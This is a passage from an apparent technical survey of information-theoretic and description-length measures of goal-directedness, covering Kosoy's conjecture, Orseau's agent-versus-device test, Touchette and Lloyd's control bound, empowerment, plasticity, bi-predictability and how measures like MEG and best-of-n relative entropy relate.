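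The most important conjecture is that very goal-directed agents have well-defined goals. If true, it would answer much of Armstrong and Mindermann's pessimism. Kosoy doesn't expect this to hold for every system, since there is no natural way to ascribe a utility function to a rock. But Kosoy does expect the possible interpretations to converge as the score rises. The first formal version was roughly that if a policy scores highly enough for two combinations of goal and prior, the best policy for one is nearly optimal for the other. Kosoy later wrote that this version was probably false, though another might work.

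In the 2023 version of the conjecture, which concerns ideal agents, if the same ideal policy is optimal for two computable utility functions, then around any given history the functions differ only in their zero point and unit. A reader asked what would happen if one changed the utility of a position that the agent never reaches, such as a weird one in Go. Kosoy accepted that this makes the conjecture "obviously false", because one can set the utility to zero after some action the agent never takes, and its policy stays optimal.

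The conjecture could be restricted to utility functions that depend only on observations, but another reader found a counterexample to this version in the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. Suppose utility depends on n, the number of times in a row an agent sees a certain signal at the start. The functions 1 − 2⁻ⁿ and 1 − 3⁻ⁿ both increase with n, and under plausible assumptions about the prior, the same policy is optimal for both. But rescaling one function and adding a constant can't produce the other. The policy is very simple, so it has a low score, and the conjecture might still hold for agents with infinite scores.

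Even a correct version might not identify a single utility function. Kosoy has the more modest aim of finding behaviour that serves the unknown goal better than the observed agent does. If the agent is already optimal, copying it is enough. The approach is useful when the agent does as well as it can with limited computing power, because someone with more computing power could pursue its goal further. It still assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants, relative to the complexity of its policy. Armstrong and Mindermann considered this kind of assumption unavoidable.

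### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues ask how probable it is that a system is an agent. In their terms, a device is a rule that turns what a system has seen and done into its next action. An agent is a utility function together with a planner that usually picks the best action for it. An observer starts with even odds between the two explanations and updates on the system's actions by Bayes's rule:

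P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

M_g is the probability of the observed actions, averaged over all the agents under consideration, and M_d is the same average over devices. In the ideal version, shorter descriptions get more weight. The negative logarithm of either average is a code length, so the logarithm of the odds is the number of bits the observer saves by describing the system as an agent rather than a device.

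Orseau and colleagues take three examples from Dennett. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is borderline because the device description, "heat when it's cold", is about as long as the agent description, "keep the temperature near the setting". For the neural network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, the device description is a huge list of weights, while the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is short. The network therefore counts as an agent, even if it reacts to each position without looking ahead.

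Evidence for an agent can build up over repeated choices. Suppose someone shuffles the eight prizes into eight positions before each of ten rounds, and a chooser takes the best prize every time. The agent explanation takes 3 bits to specify which prize the chooser wants, and then it predicts every choice. A device that reacts only to positions can do no better than guess, which takes 3 bits a round, or 30 bits in all, so the agent explanation is ahead by 27 bits. With only one round, it takes 3 bits to specify either the prize or the position, and the odds stay even. The result also depends on what the devices can perceive. If they can read the prizes' labels, the odds stay even over ten rounds too, because "take the one marked 7" is as short as "it wants the one worth 7".

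The ideal version has a more general problem of this kind. A universal programming language can express planning, so an observer can redescribe any agent as a device by adding an interpreter that works out which actions serve the goal. If that interpreter takes 10 bits, the odds in favour of an agent can never rise much above 1,000 to 1, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest replacing the Solomonoff prior with the speed prior, which also penalizes long computations, including a device's planning. But the framework doesn't penalize agents for planning, so if the observer can also redescribe any device as an agent, everything may start to look like an agent. To counter this, they propose doubling the penalty for the length of an agent's utility function, which seems rather arbitrary.

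### The gridworld experiments

In 2018, Orseau and colleagues tried a simplified version on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each candidate agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons and made mistakes at some fixed rate. Each candidate device reacted only to its last move and the contents of the next square in that direction. There were more than 10¹⁴ possible deterministic devices, but none could detect a balloon beyond the next square. The researchers chose the triangle's moves themselves and compared the code lengths of the agent and device explanations.

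| Behaviour | As a device (nats) | As an agent (nats) | Saving from the agent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | −19.47 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | −25.46 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 6.85 |
| Reaching the blue balloon by a detour | 83.53 | 72.04 | 11.49 |
| Changing from one balloon to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | 34.18 |
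| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | −2.47 |

The direct route to the magenta balloon gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The detour to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it gives even higher odds because the balloon was hard to reach and a long journey provides more evidence. The triangle that switched goals looks like an agent only if the observer allows for changes of goal. With a fixed goal, the agent explanation needs 92.14 nats, and the device explanation is strongly favoured.

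The test gave random movement a 92% probability of being a device, but both explanations fit poorly. Guessing uniformly among four moves would take 138.6 nats, less than either explanation. Because the test has no third option, "probably a device" can mean merely that the agent explanation was slightly worse. MEG, by contrast, gives a random policy a score of zero.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* describes this test as the work most closely related to MEG. The two use different baselines and also treat mistakes differently. In Orseau and colleagues' model, agents are as likely to make a disastrous mistake as a harmless one, so the model would probably have handled the random moves in CliffWorld much better than MEG.

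Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective and suggest that the prior could reflect the observer's knowledge and computing power. They therefore don't claim the objectivity that Rajcic and Søgaard consider impossible.

### What no program can compute

No program can compute the ideal version of either measure. Orseau and colleagues' version averages over all computable devices and reward functions. Kosoy's requires Kolmogorov complexities as well as expected utilities under the Solomonoff prior. Kosoy points out that some digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program eventually halts, could be used to approximate those expected utilities. But a policy that contains the digits is longer, and the added length counts against it.

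High scores are also harder to establish than low ones. For a given goal and prior, finding a short policy that does as well as the observed one shows that the score is low. To establish a high score, someone would have to prove that no such policy exists, and therefore that the observed policy is itself complex. Gregory Chaitin showed that a consistent formal system can't prove that any particular object has a complexity above a certain limit, which depends on the system. Adding a penalty for computing time helps in principle, because programs that run for too long can then be ignored. Exhaustive search can then find the program with the lowest total of length and time penalty for a given circuit, but it takes exponentially long.

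The gridworld version avoids the difficulty by considering only four goals and very short-sighted devices, so its code lengths are easy to compute. However, a triangle that took the shortest path to a corner with no balloon might well be classified as a device.

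## Measures built on mutual information

Measures built on mutual information count the bits that pass between a system and its surroundings, without specifying any goal. Measures built on description length have to compare possible goals, so they can miss a system whose goal isn't under consideration. Some mutual information measures track how much a system's actions depend on what it observes, and others track how much the world depends on its actions.

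### How much a look can help

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd (2000) studied controllers, devices that steer a system toward a desired state and hold it there. If a system ends up in much the same state wherever it started, its final state has low entropy, so they measured a controller's success as H(X) − H(X′), the entropy of the system's state before the controller acts minus the entropy afterwards.

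A blind controller chooses its action, C, without observing X. A sighted controller observes X, perhaps imperfectly, and can adapt its action to what it sees. (Engineers call these open-loop and closed-loop control. The plainer terms come from *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a guide to the result.) Let B be the largest entropy reduction that any blind controller can achieve from any starting distribution. Touchette and Lloyd proved that

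H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X; C),

where I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's initial state and the controller's action. Each bit of information is worth at most one bit of entropy reduction beyond B.

Their original proof adds the surroundings to the system and controller, so that the total entropy stays constant. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gave a more direct one. Suppose a sighted controller has chosen a particular action c. The choice reveals something about X, so the distribution of X given c is usually narrower than the original. But a blind controller could have applied the same fixed action to a system that started with this narrower distribution, so the entropy falls by at most B:

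H(X′ | C = c) ≥ H(X | C = c) − B.

Averaging over the actions gives

H(X′ | C) ≥ H(X | C) − B.

Knowing the action cannot raise the entropy of X′ on average, so H(X′) is at least H(X′ | C), and therefore at least H(X | C) − B. Subtracting from H(X) gives

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X | C) + B = I(X; C) + B.

In their simplest example, a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can flip it or leave it alone. Neither action sends both states to the same state, so a blind controller can't reduce the entropy and B is zero. A controller that looks at the switch and flips it only if it is on always leaves it off. It gains 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy, the most the theorem allows.

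If the controller misreads the switch 10% of the time, the switch ends up on 10% of the time and has 0.47 bits of entropy left. The reading carries 0.53 bits of information, and the entropy falls by the same amount. But a reading can also carry information without the entropy falling. If the switch is on only 10% of the time to begin with, a reading with the same error rate carries 0.21 bits, yet the switch still ends up on 10% of the time. A reading of "on" is now as likely to be wrong as right, so flipping the switch in response doesn't make it more likely to be off.

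The amount of entropy a controller removes also depends on how it uses a reading. Suppose a room's temperature varies around its target with three times the variance of the thermometer's errors, and both follow bell curves. One reading then carries 1 bit of information about the temperature. A controller that corrects for the whole measured deviation from the target passes the thermometer's errors on to the room and removes only 0.79 bits of entropy. Correcting for three quarters of that deviation removes the full bit.

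In a chaotic system, small differences between states grow, and B may be negative. If every available action doubles the spread of possible states, the controller needs at least one bit of information per step to keep the entropy from rising.

### Inferring sight from results

The theorem also implies that if a system reduces entropy by more than B, its actions must carry at least that excess in information about the initial state. Suppose someone shuffles the eight prizes into closed boxes. The 40,320 possible arrangements have an entropy of 15.3 bits. Choosing a box blindly removes at most 12.3 bits, the entropy of the arrangement of the other seven prizes. Always getting the best prize removes all 15.3 bits, so it requires at least 3 bits of information, which is exactly the amount needed to identify the box that holds the best prize.

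The inference is weaker for the better-of-two chooser. The two draws have 6 bits of entropy, and keeping one of them blindly removes at most 3. The better prize has 2.73 bits, so the chooser has removed 3.27 and must have used at least 0.27 bits of information. The chooser actually used 0.875 bits. The numbers are the same for a chooser who keeps the worse draw, because the theorem doesn't depend on which prizes are better.

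B has to allow for every starting distribution. Suppose a safe has two equally likely codes. The right code puts the safe in one particular state, but the wrong code puts it in one of 1,024 others at random. A blind guess raises the entropy from 1 bit to 6, while a controller who knows the code lowers it to 0, so 1 bit of information makes a difference of 6 bits. The theorem still holds because B also covers a safe whose code never varies. That safe has no entropy before or after the right code is entered, so B is zero, and the 1-bit reduction by the controller who knows the code in the first case matches its 1 bit of information.

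The theorem also limits only the total reduction in entropy, so successive bits of information can contribute very different amounts. In a game described in *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a computer picks a random string of five binary digits and a player also enters one. If the strings match, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs its own string. If the player sees none of the computer's digits, the best strategy leaves 4.94 bits of entropy in the output. Seeing one digit lowers this only to 4.85, seeing four lowers it to 2.83, and seeing all five lowers it to 0. B is 1 bit here, so the total reduction of 5 bits is within the limit of 6.

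This allowance for starting distributions would make a similar theorem about expected utility useless. A policy's expected gain in utility is an average over pairs of starting states and actions, so it can't exceed the gain from the best pair. A blind controller that starts in that state and always takes that action does at least as well as any sighted one, so the information term never matters. Entropy behaves differently because a mixture of distributions can have more entropy than any of the distributions in it.

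Entropy can also be low when the goal isn't achieved. *Goal directed optimisation requires information* (2026) gives the example of someone who has to go out, with an umbrella if it is raining and without one if it isn't, when the chance of rain is 50%. Staying at home makes failure certain, which removes all the entropy from the outcome without any knowledge of the weather. Always going out suitably equipped removes the same amount, so Touchette and Lloyd's theorem doesn't imply that a person who does this has any information about the weather.

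The proposed remedy specifies a goal distribution and measures the relative entropy from it to the actual outcomes. Without information about the weather, the best policy succeeds half the time and falls short of the goal by 1 bit. A new theorem shows that someone who always succeeds must have at least 1 bit of information about the weather. For imperfect success, a correction term weakens the bound. This inference is more useful than the original one, but only because the analyst has supplied a goal.

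### Can one bit unlock a million?

Wentworth asked a similar question in *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock* but measured optimization differently. The agent receives a randomly chosen goal G, makes an observation O that is independent of G, and then acts. The action and O together determine the outcome Y. Wentworth measures optimization, in bits, as the largest possible value of I(G; Y), which is how much someone who saw only the outcome could learn about the goal. He conjectured that observing N bits could add at most N bits of optimization.

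The switch example fits the conjecture. An agent who can't see the switch leaves it on half the time whatever the goal, so the outcome contains no information about the goal. If the agent can see the switch, it can leave it on or off as the goal requires, and the outcome then contains 1 bit of information about the goal.

A channel protected by a password is a counterexample to the conjecture. Suppose the channel transmits a million-bit message if the sender also enters a random 50-bit password, and outputs zero otherwise. A sender who guesses the password has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of being right, and so transmits about a billionth of a bit on average. A sender who has seen the password transmits a million bits. The message could be any length, so 50 bits of observation can add any number of bits of optimization.

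A one-bit observation can raise the measure by more than one bit. For example, the eight prizes could be in a machine whose lock has two positions, with the correct one chosen at random. The agent picks a position and a prize, and gets the prize only if the position is correct. An agent that can't see the correct position gets the chosen prize half the time, which gives 1.5 bits. An agent that can see it can get any of the eight prizes, or deliberately get nothing, which gives log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. With 1,024 prizes, the same one-bit observation adds 5 bits.

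This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, which is about how narrow the range of outcomes is. Wentworth's measure is about how many different outcomes an agent can choose between. If a sender has one particular message, the output is almost certain to be zero without the password and certain to be the message with it. The entropy is close to zero in both cases, so Touchette and Lloyd's measure hardly distinguishes them. The million bits appear only when one considers all the messages the sender might have wanted to send.

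*Do-Divergence* measures the observation's value in a third way, and that value again has an upper limit. It compares the actual outcomes with those the agent would get if it took each action just as often but independently of its observations. The mutual information between observations and actions is defined as the relative entropy between their joint distributions in these two cases. Outcomes depend on observations and actions in the same way in both cases, so by the data-processing inequality, the relative entropy between the two outcome distributions can't exceed this mutual information. In the password example, the observation raises the probability of one particular message from 2⁻⁵⁰ to 1, so the outcomes' relative entropy is exactly 50 bits.

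The same theorem applies to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a door between two halves of a container. To move n molecules to one side, the demon needs at least n bits of mutual information between its actions and its observations.

A commenter on Wentworth's question objected that the world doesn't generally work like a lock, because otherwise a short formula or gesture could have enormous effects, as in magic. Another commenter replied that knowing which catalyst to use in the Haber process lets people make large amounts of food and explosives. The first answered that this is knowledge of laws rather than of the world's current state, and that people can summarize laws briefly only because laws are regular. This distinction helps, but it doesn't restore the conjecture, because a safe's combination is a fact about the current state and a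 real safe can contain a lot of valuable things.

### Where the entropy goes

In 2025 Daniel C, who works with Aram Ebtekar on the thermodynamics of computation, distinguished three ways an agent can lower a subsystem's entropy without breaking the second law. The agent can release heat, store a record in its own memory, or use information it already has about the subsystem.

A heavy spring could force the switch to "off" from either position and turn the missing bit into heat. Or a controller with a blank one-bit memory can copy the switch's position and then flip the switch if the memory holds "on". The table shows how the copy and the flip change the entropies.

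| Stage | Switch | Memory | Mutual information | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After looking | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After flipping if necessary | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The total is the sum of the two entropies minus the mutual information, and it never changes. Over the whole process, the bit moves from the switch to the memory. An agent that starts from the second row, with the information already in its memory, can clear the switch by using up the mutual information, without raising the entropy of anything. Touchette and Lloyd's bound describes the same exchange, but it doesn't account for clearing the memory before the controller can be used again.

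Daniel C also argues that entropy shouldn't be based on probability in this setting. A demon with a finite memory can keep sorting molecules until it runs out of space. How much more sorting it can do should depend only on the demon. But Shannon entropy depends on a probability distribution over the memory's states, so it can change when an observer revises that distribution, even if the demon stays the same.

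Algorithmic entropy avoids this by using the Kolmogorov complexity of the memory's actual contents, assuming the physical states are divided into cells of equal size. If the memory contains a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, the demon can compress its record and free almost all the space, even though someone who considers every sequence equally likely would assign the memory a million bits of entropy. The demon can't compress the record if the digits have no pattern. The complexity of the gas's arrangement likewise determines how much memory the demon needs to record it.

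On this account, beliefs still matter, but as physical facts. An observer who learns what is in the demon's memory has a record of it in their own brain. That record shares information with the memory, and the observer could use it to help clear the memory. The demon seems capable of more from this observer's point of view because the demon and the observer together can do more than the demon alone.

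This is a good reason not to treat the entropy of a physical system as mere opinion. But algorithmic entropy still depends on how someone divides the states into cells and which programming language they choose. Daniel C cites an argument by Ebtekar and Marcus Hutter that the language makes little difference for realistic computers. That is plausible for the molecules in a gas, but for a single switch, the language affects the entropy more than the switch's position does. Because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, a demon may also never find out that its memory is compressible.

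### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 to measure how much an agent can influence what it will later observe. For a sequence of n actions, Aⁿ, and the agent's observation after them, S, empowerment is

max I(Aⁿ; S),

where the maximum is over all probability distributions of the actions. It is the capacity of the channel from actions to observations, meaning the most information the agent could send to its own future sensors. Because the mutual information equals H(S) − H(S | Aⁿ), empowerment is high when many different observations are possible and each sequence of actions has a predictable result.

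An agent that can take any of the eight prizes has 3 bits of empowerment. This is the maximum mutual information between its choice and the prize it gets, which it would reach by choosing all eight equally often. Empowerment measures an agent's opportunities rather than its behaviour, so an agent that always takes the best prize has the same 3 bits as one that always takes the worst or picks at random.

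Someone who chooses between two draws has less empowerment than the free chooser. Empowerment is 1 bit if the draws differ, because the choice then determines which of two prizes the person gets, and 0 if the draws are the same. The average is 0.875 bits, whether the person keeps the better prize, keeps the worse one or tosses a coin. The unreliable courier reduces the free chooser's empowerment from 3 bits to 0.78, the same fall as in Wentworth's relative entropy.

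An agent's empowerment depends on what it can observe. If it sees only whether its prize is among the best four, its empowerment is 1 bit. If the best prize comes in eight colours and the agent can choose and see the colour, it can distinguish fifteen results and its empowerment is 3.91 bits, even if nobody cares about colour. Extra buttons that all deliver the same prize do not increase empowerment.

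Wentworth's measure is also a channel capacity, but its input is a policy, which can respond to observations, rather than a fixed sequence of actions. Seeing the switch therefore raises the score from 0 to 1 bit.

Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, includes empowerment and curiosity in a definition of agency. Kapelko classifies acquiring resources and avoiding interference, which help with almost any goal, as forms of empowerment. The classification fits, because both keep options open. But an agent may have many options by luck, and pursuing a goal may involve giving options up. For example, a person who spends their savings on a house has fewer choices afterwards but may have exactly what they wanted.

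### Plasticity

In 2025 David Abel and colleagues paired empowerment with plasticity, the extent to which an agent's observations influence its actions. They define both with a generalized form of directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990. Ordinary mutual information is symmetric, so it can't show which of two sequences influences the other. Directed information from X to Y adds up, step by step, what the X's so far reveal about the next Y beyond what the earlier Y's already reveal:

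Σ I(X₁, …, X_t; Y_t | Y₁, …, Y_{t−1}).

Plasticity is the directed information from an agent's observations to its actions, and empowerment is the directed information from its actions to its observations. Here both describe what a particular agent actually does, so this version of empowerment does not take a maximum over hypothetical behaviour.

The better-of-two chooser shows how plasticity and empowerment differ. The draws determine which prize this person keeps, except when the two draws are equal, so the plasticity is 0.875 bits. Someone who has seen the draws can predict the final prize, so the choice adds no information about it and the empowerment is zero. A person who tosses a coin has zero plasticity, because the draws don't influence the choice, and 0.875 bits of empowerment, because the choice determines the prize whenever the draws differ.

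Abel and colleagues proved that plasticity and empowerment have a joint upper limit. Over any period, the mutual information between the full sequences of observations and actions is the sum of the directed information each way, and it can't exceed the entropy of either sequence. An agent that chooses among eight actions for n rounds therefore has at most 3n bits of plasticity and empowerment combined, and the limit is lower if it has fewer than eight possible observations.

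At the limit, an agent can gain plasticity only by losing empowerment, but below the limit it can increase both. Someone who always keeps the first draw has neither, so either could rise without reducing the other. The theorem limits only the total and doesn't imply that the two usually trade off.

### Bi-predictability

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, propose a ratio instead of a number of bits. Let S be what an agent observes, A its action and S′ the result. Their bi-predictability is

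P = I(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)).

The numerator measures how well the observation and action together predict the result. The denominator adds up the entropies of all three variables.

The ratio can't exceed one half. The mutual information in the numerator is at most H(S′) and also at most the joint entropy of S and A, which is at most H(S) + H(A). Adding these two limits shows that twice the numerator is at most the denominator.

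Hafez and colleagues also state that agency lowers the upper limit on P further, but their derivation doesn't prove this. Someone who freely picks one of the eight prizes, each with equal probability, has 3 bits of entropy in the action, 3 in the result and none in the observation. The action determines the result, so P is 3/6, or one half.

Their definition of agency excludes this case. It requires the uncertainty about the result, given the observation and action, to differ from the uncertainty about the observation and action, given the result. Both uncertainties are zero at the ceiling of one half, so an agent in their sense must score below it, but can come arbitrarily close.

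A higher ratio doesn't mean more purposeful behaviour. The better-of-two chooser has 6 bits of entropy in the draws, 1 in the choice and 2.73 in the prize, and so scores 2.73/9.73, or 0.28. Someone who chooses by tossing a coin scores slightly higher, at 3/10. For someone who can choose freely and always takes the best prize, every entropy is zero, so the ratio is undefined.

In 600 simulations of a double pendulum, which has no actions, Hafez and colleagues found that the ratio averaged about 0.47 to 0.48. It averaged 0.33 for trained agents controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The researchers interpret the gap as the effect of agency, but some of it may arise because the denominator counts the same information twice when the observation largely determines the action. If the observation, action and result have equal entropy, the ratio is only one third even when each determines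 the other two.

Bi-predictability may be more useful for detecting faults. The researchers disturbed HalfCheetah in eight ways, such as changing gravity or adding noise to its observations. An alarm based on P and three related quantities detected 89% of 168 disturbances, compared with 44% for an alarm based on reward, and typically reacted more than four times as fast. Part of this advantage comes from using four signals, which provide more chances to raise an alarm than one. In conversations between language models, P correlated with the similarity of the texts in 85% of test conditions, but with another model's quality ratings in only 44%. A change in P can therefore indicate that an interaction has changed, but not whether it is going well.

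## What has been proved about how the measures relate

Garrabrant's measure gives the better-of-two chooser 0.247 bits, and maximum entropy goal-directedness gives it 0.245. These values are close even though the first measure came from a search for axioms and the second from Dennett's philosophy. Several theorems connect the measures, and one of them explains this near-agreement. Some of the theorems are published. The others are short derivations from the definitions, and most of them cover only a single decision.

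### The cheapest way to guarantee a result

The prize worth 6 scores 2 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. If the default distribution is restricted to the two best prizes, its relative entropy from the original default is also 2 bits. Van Erven and Harremoës's result about conditioning on an event implies that the two quantities are equal for every outcome, provided the default is restricted to outcomes at least as good. The equality also holds when relative entropy is replaced by a Rényi divergence of any order.

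A short derivation adds that nothing else guarantees so good a result with less disturbance. Let A be the set of outcomes at least as good as x. If a distribution p′ produces only outcomes in A, the logarithm in the relative entropy splits into two parts:

D(p′‖p) = D(p′‖p restricted to A) + log(1/p(A)).

The first part is never negative, and it is zero only if p′ is the restricted default. Therefore

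OP(x) = min D(p′‖p), over all p′ that always do at least as well as x.

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky called the score a negentropy relative to a preference ordering. That name is exact when the default is uniform. A uniform distribution over the two best prizes has an entropy of 1 bit, which is 2 bits less than the default's 3.

Garrabrant's gain term has nearly the same form, but it requires p′ to do as well only on average, and it puts the default first in the relative entropy. If we keep the average but use the order above, the minimum cannot rise, because every distribution that guarantees a worth of 6 also averages at least 6. In this case it falls from 2 bits to 1.01. For a chooser whose results vary, the least relative entropy needed to match its average worth is also never more than its average Yudkowsky score, because this minimum is a convex function of the average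 worth. For the better-of-two chooser, the two numbers are 0.245 and 1.61 bits.

Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence also takes a minimum over the options that do at least as well, but the options are policies rather than outcomes, and it minimizes program length rather than disturbance. Kosoy remarked that for a fixed goal and prior, this is essentially Yudkowsky's measure, if each policy has a weight of 2 to the power of minus its complexity. Half of this claim is easy to prove. Yudkowsky's score can't exceed the length of the shortest policy that does well enough, because the score is minus the logarithm of the total weight of all such policies, and that total is at least as large as its largest term.

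The other half is only "essentially" true, because many long policies can together outweigh one short one. Suppose the shortest policy that wins often enough at some game takes 900 bits, and 2⁵⁰ others of 940 bits each win just as often. The longer ones have a total weight of 2⁵⁰ × 2⁻⁹⁴⁰ = 2⁻⁸⁹⁰, so Yudkowsky's score is about 890 bits, while Kosoy's starts from 900. Kosoy's measure then subtracts terms for the goal and the prior and uses the best combination of goal and prior, which has no counterpart in Yudkowsky's measure.

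### Keeping the best of many draws

Yudkowsky's average score and Wentworth's relative entropy are easiest to compare when the default distribution is continuous, so that ties never happen. A random draw from it then scores at least t nats with probability e⁻ᵗ, whatever the outcomes are and however someone ranks them, so default scores follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1 nat.

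Someone who keeps the best of n draws keeps the largest of n such scores. The smallest averages 1/n nats, the next exceeds it by 1/(n − 1) on average, and so on, so the largest averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The relative entropy from the default is

ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves this by the same reduction to exponential variables. The paper studies a common way to improve a language model's answers, which is to generate n answers and keep the one a reward model rates highest. Mroueh also gives the relative entropy in the opposite order, n − 1 − ln n nats.

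| Draws | Yudkowsky's average (bits) | The same, minus the default's average | Relative entropy from the default | Relative entropy, default first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 3.92 | 2.48 | 1.74 | 7.10 |
| 64 | 6.84 | 5.40 | 4.58 | 84.9 |
| 1,024 | 10.83 | 9.39 | 8.56 | 1,466 |

Yudkowsky's score, minus its average under the default, stays within 0.83 bits (0.577 nats) of the relative entropy for any number of draws n. The difference rises with n toward that limit, which is Euler's constant in nats. Both measures grow by about one bit when n doubles. If the default is instead the first argument of the relative entropy, the relative entropy grows in proportion to n.

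Many researchers had used ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact relative entropy for language models, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound when outcomes are discrete. In their example with two equally likely answers, the true value never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For the eight prizes, the formula is nearly right for two draws, giving 0.279 bits against a true value of 0.270. For 21 draws it gives 3.02 bits, which is above the 3-bit maximum for eight prizes, and the true value is 2.66.

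The close agreement is special to keeping the best of several draws. For choosers in general, a short derivation gives a one-sided limit. The least disturbing way to raise the average score from 1 nat to m is to stretch the exponential distribution of scores until its average is m. The relative entropy is then

m − 1 − ln m nats,

and any other way of reaching that average has at least as much. An average score of 10 nats, for example, requires a relative entropy of at least 6.7. The limit also holds for discrete outcomes when m is at least 1, because breaking ties at random leaves the relative entropy unchanged and can only raise the average score.

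The average score places no upper limit on the relative entropy. If an agent always lands in a very narrow band of outcomes that random draws beat about 37% of the time, its average score is about 1 nat, the same as for the default. The relative entropy is the surprisal of the band, which grows without limit as the band narrows.

### One formula for three measures

Relative entropy has a second definition, which information theorists call the Donsker–Varadhan formula:

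D(q‖p) = max {E_q[f] − ln E_p[e^f]}.

The maximum is over all functions f that assign a number to each outcome, and the result is in nats. Mroueh uses the formula to prove an upper bound on how much reward is possible for a given relative entropy. Garivier and colleagues use it in a proof about the bandit quantity that coincides with Garrabrant's gain term.

Now restrict f to multiples of one utility function, βu, and let p be a uniform choice among n actions. For action x, a soft-optimal policy's log-probability, minus that of a uniform guess, is

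βu(x) − ln E_p[e^(βu)].

Averaging this over the observed policy q and choosing the best β gives both the definition of MEG for a single decision without observations and the restricted Donsker–Varadhan formula. So relative entropy is the highest score over all functions, and MEG is the highest score when only multiples of one utility function are allowed.

Wentworth's conversion of utilities into code lengths fits the same formula with β fixed in advance. A uniform code uses 3 bits for each prize. A code that uses one bit less for each unit of worth averages 3.18 bits for the better-of-two chooser, 0.18 more than the uniform code. Fitting the scale to this chooser instead gives 0.39 bits per unit of worth and an average of 2.755 bits. The MEG score is the resulting reduction from the uniform code, 0.245 bits.

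The saving for a fixed scale is therefore always at most MEG, which is at most the relative entropy. The gap between MEG and the relative entropy equals the relative entropy of the chooser's distribution from the soft-optimal one with the same average worth. For the better-of-two chooser, this gap is 0.025 bits.

In the restricted formula, the observed policy q enters only through its expected utility. A short derivation extends this to any Markov decision process. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives the rate at which the prediction improves with β, and this rate depends on the observed policy only through its expected utility. At β = 0 the prediction is no better than a uniform guess, so the same is true of the whole score. This is why the lopsided mouse and the evenly skilled mouse scored the same. Known-utility MEG also gives a methodical policy and a lucky mixture the same score if their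 expected utilities are equal.

One can test MEG against MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's six requirements by taking uniform choice as the default and using the optional negative sign for policies that do worse than random. For a single decision, MEG is invariant to scaling and translation, and it is zero when expected utility is unchanged from the default. It is also strictly monotonic, because its slope with respect to expected utility is the absolute value of β. This is true for losses as well as gains, whereas Garrabrant's measure is not strictly monotonic for losses.

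Continuity holds except at extremes. If the value of the prize worth 6 rises gradually to that of the best prize, a policy of always taking the best prize scores 3 bits until the two are tied and then drops to 2, as it does on Yudkowsky's measure. Convex-linearity fails, because someone who tosses a coin to decide between drawing at random and taking the best prize scores 0.45 bits, whereas the scores for those two strategies average 1.5.

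### Swapping the arguments

For a gain on a single decision without observations, MEG is the least relative entropy from a uniform default needed to reach the same expected utility. This is Garrabrant's gain term with the arguments of the relative entropy swapped. Statisticians use both versions as standard methods for reweighting a sample so that its average matches a required value while the weights stay as equal as possible. *Empirical phi-divergence test statistics for testing simple null hypotheses* (2015) notes that swapping the arguments turns empirical likelihood, which uses Garrabrant's order, into exponential tilting, which uses MEG's.

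*Point estimation with exponentially tilted empirical likelihood* (2007) treats both methods as members of one family, the Cressie–Read discrepancies, with a parameter γ. In the present notation the discrepancy is

Σ p(x)[(p′(x)/p(x))^(γ+1) − 1] / (γ(γ + 1)),

with limits where the denominator is zero. As *Cressie Read Power Divergence for Moment-Based Estimation* (2026) sets out, γ = −1 gives empirical likelihood, γ = 0 gives exponential tilting and γ = 1 gives Pearson's chi-squared divergence. Applied to the prizes, with nats converted to bits, the family gives the following scores.

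| γ | Least disturbance for an average of 4.81 | The better-of-two chooser's own disturbance | Least disturbance for always taking the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (Garrabrant) | 0.247 | 0.381 | ∞ |
| 0 (MEG) | 0.245 | 0.270 | 3 |
| 1 (chi-squared) | 0.237 | 0.237 | 5.05 |

The first column shows why Garrabrant's measure and MEG nearly agree. For small gains, every member of the family gives about the same value in nats, which is half the square of the gain in standard deviations. The better-of-two chooser gains 0.57 standard deviations, and half of 0.57 squared is 0.164 nats, or 0.237 bits. At γ = 1 the formula is exact for averages from 3.5 to 5. A commenter suggested measuring optimization in standard deviations, and that measure therefore also belongs to the family once it is squared and halved.

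The second column shows that the share of the better-of-two chooser's disturbance that counts as wasted depends on γ. About 35% was unnecessary in Garrabrant's order and 9% in MEG's order. At γ = 1 none of it was, because the distribution nearest to the default with that average is exactly the chooser's own, (2x + 1)/64.

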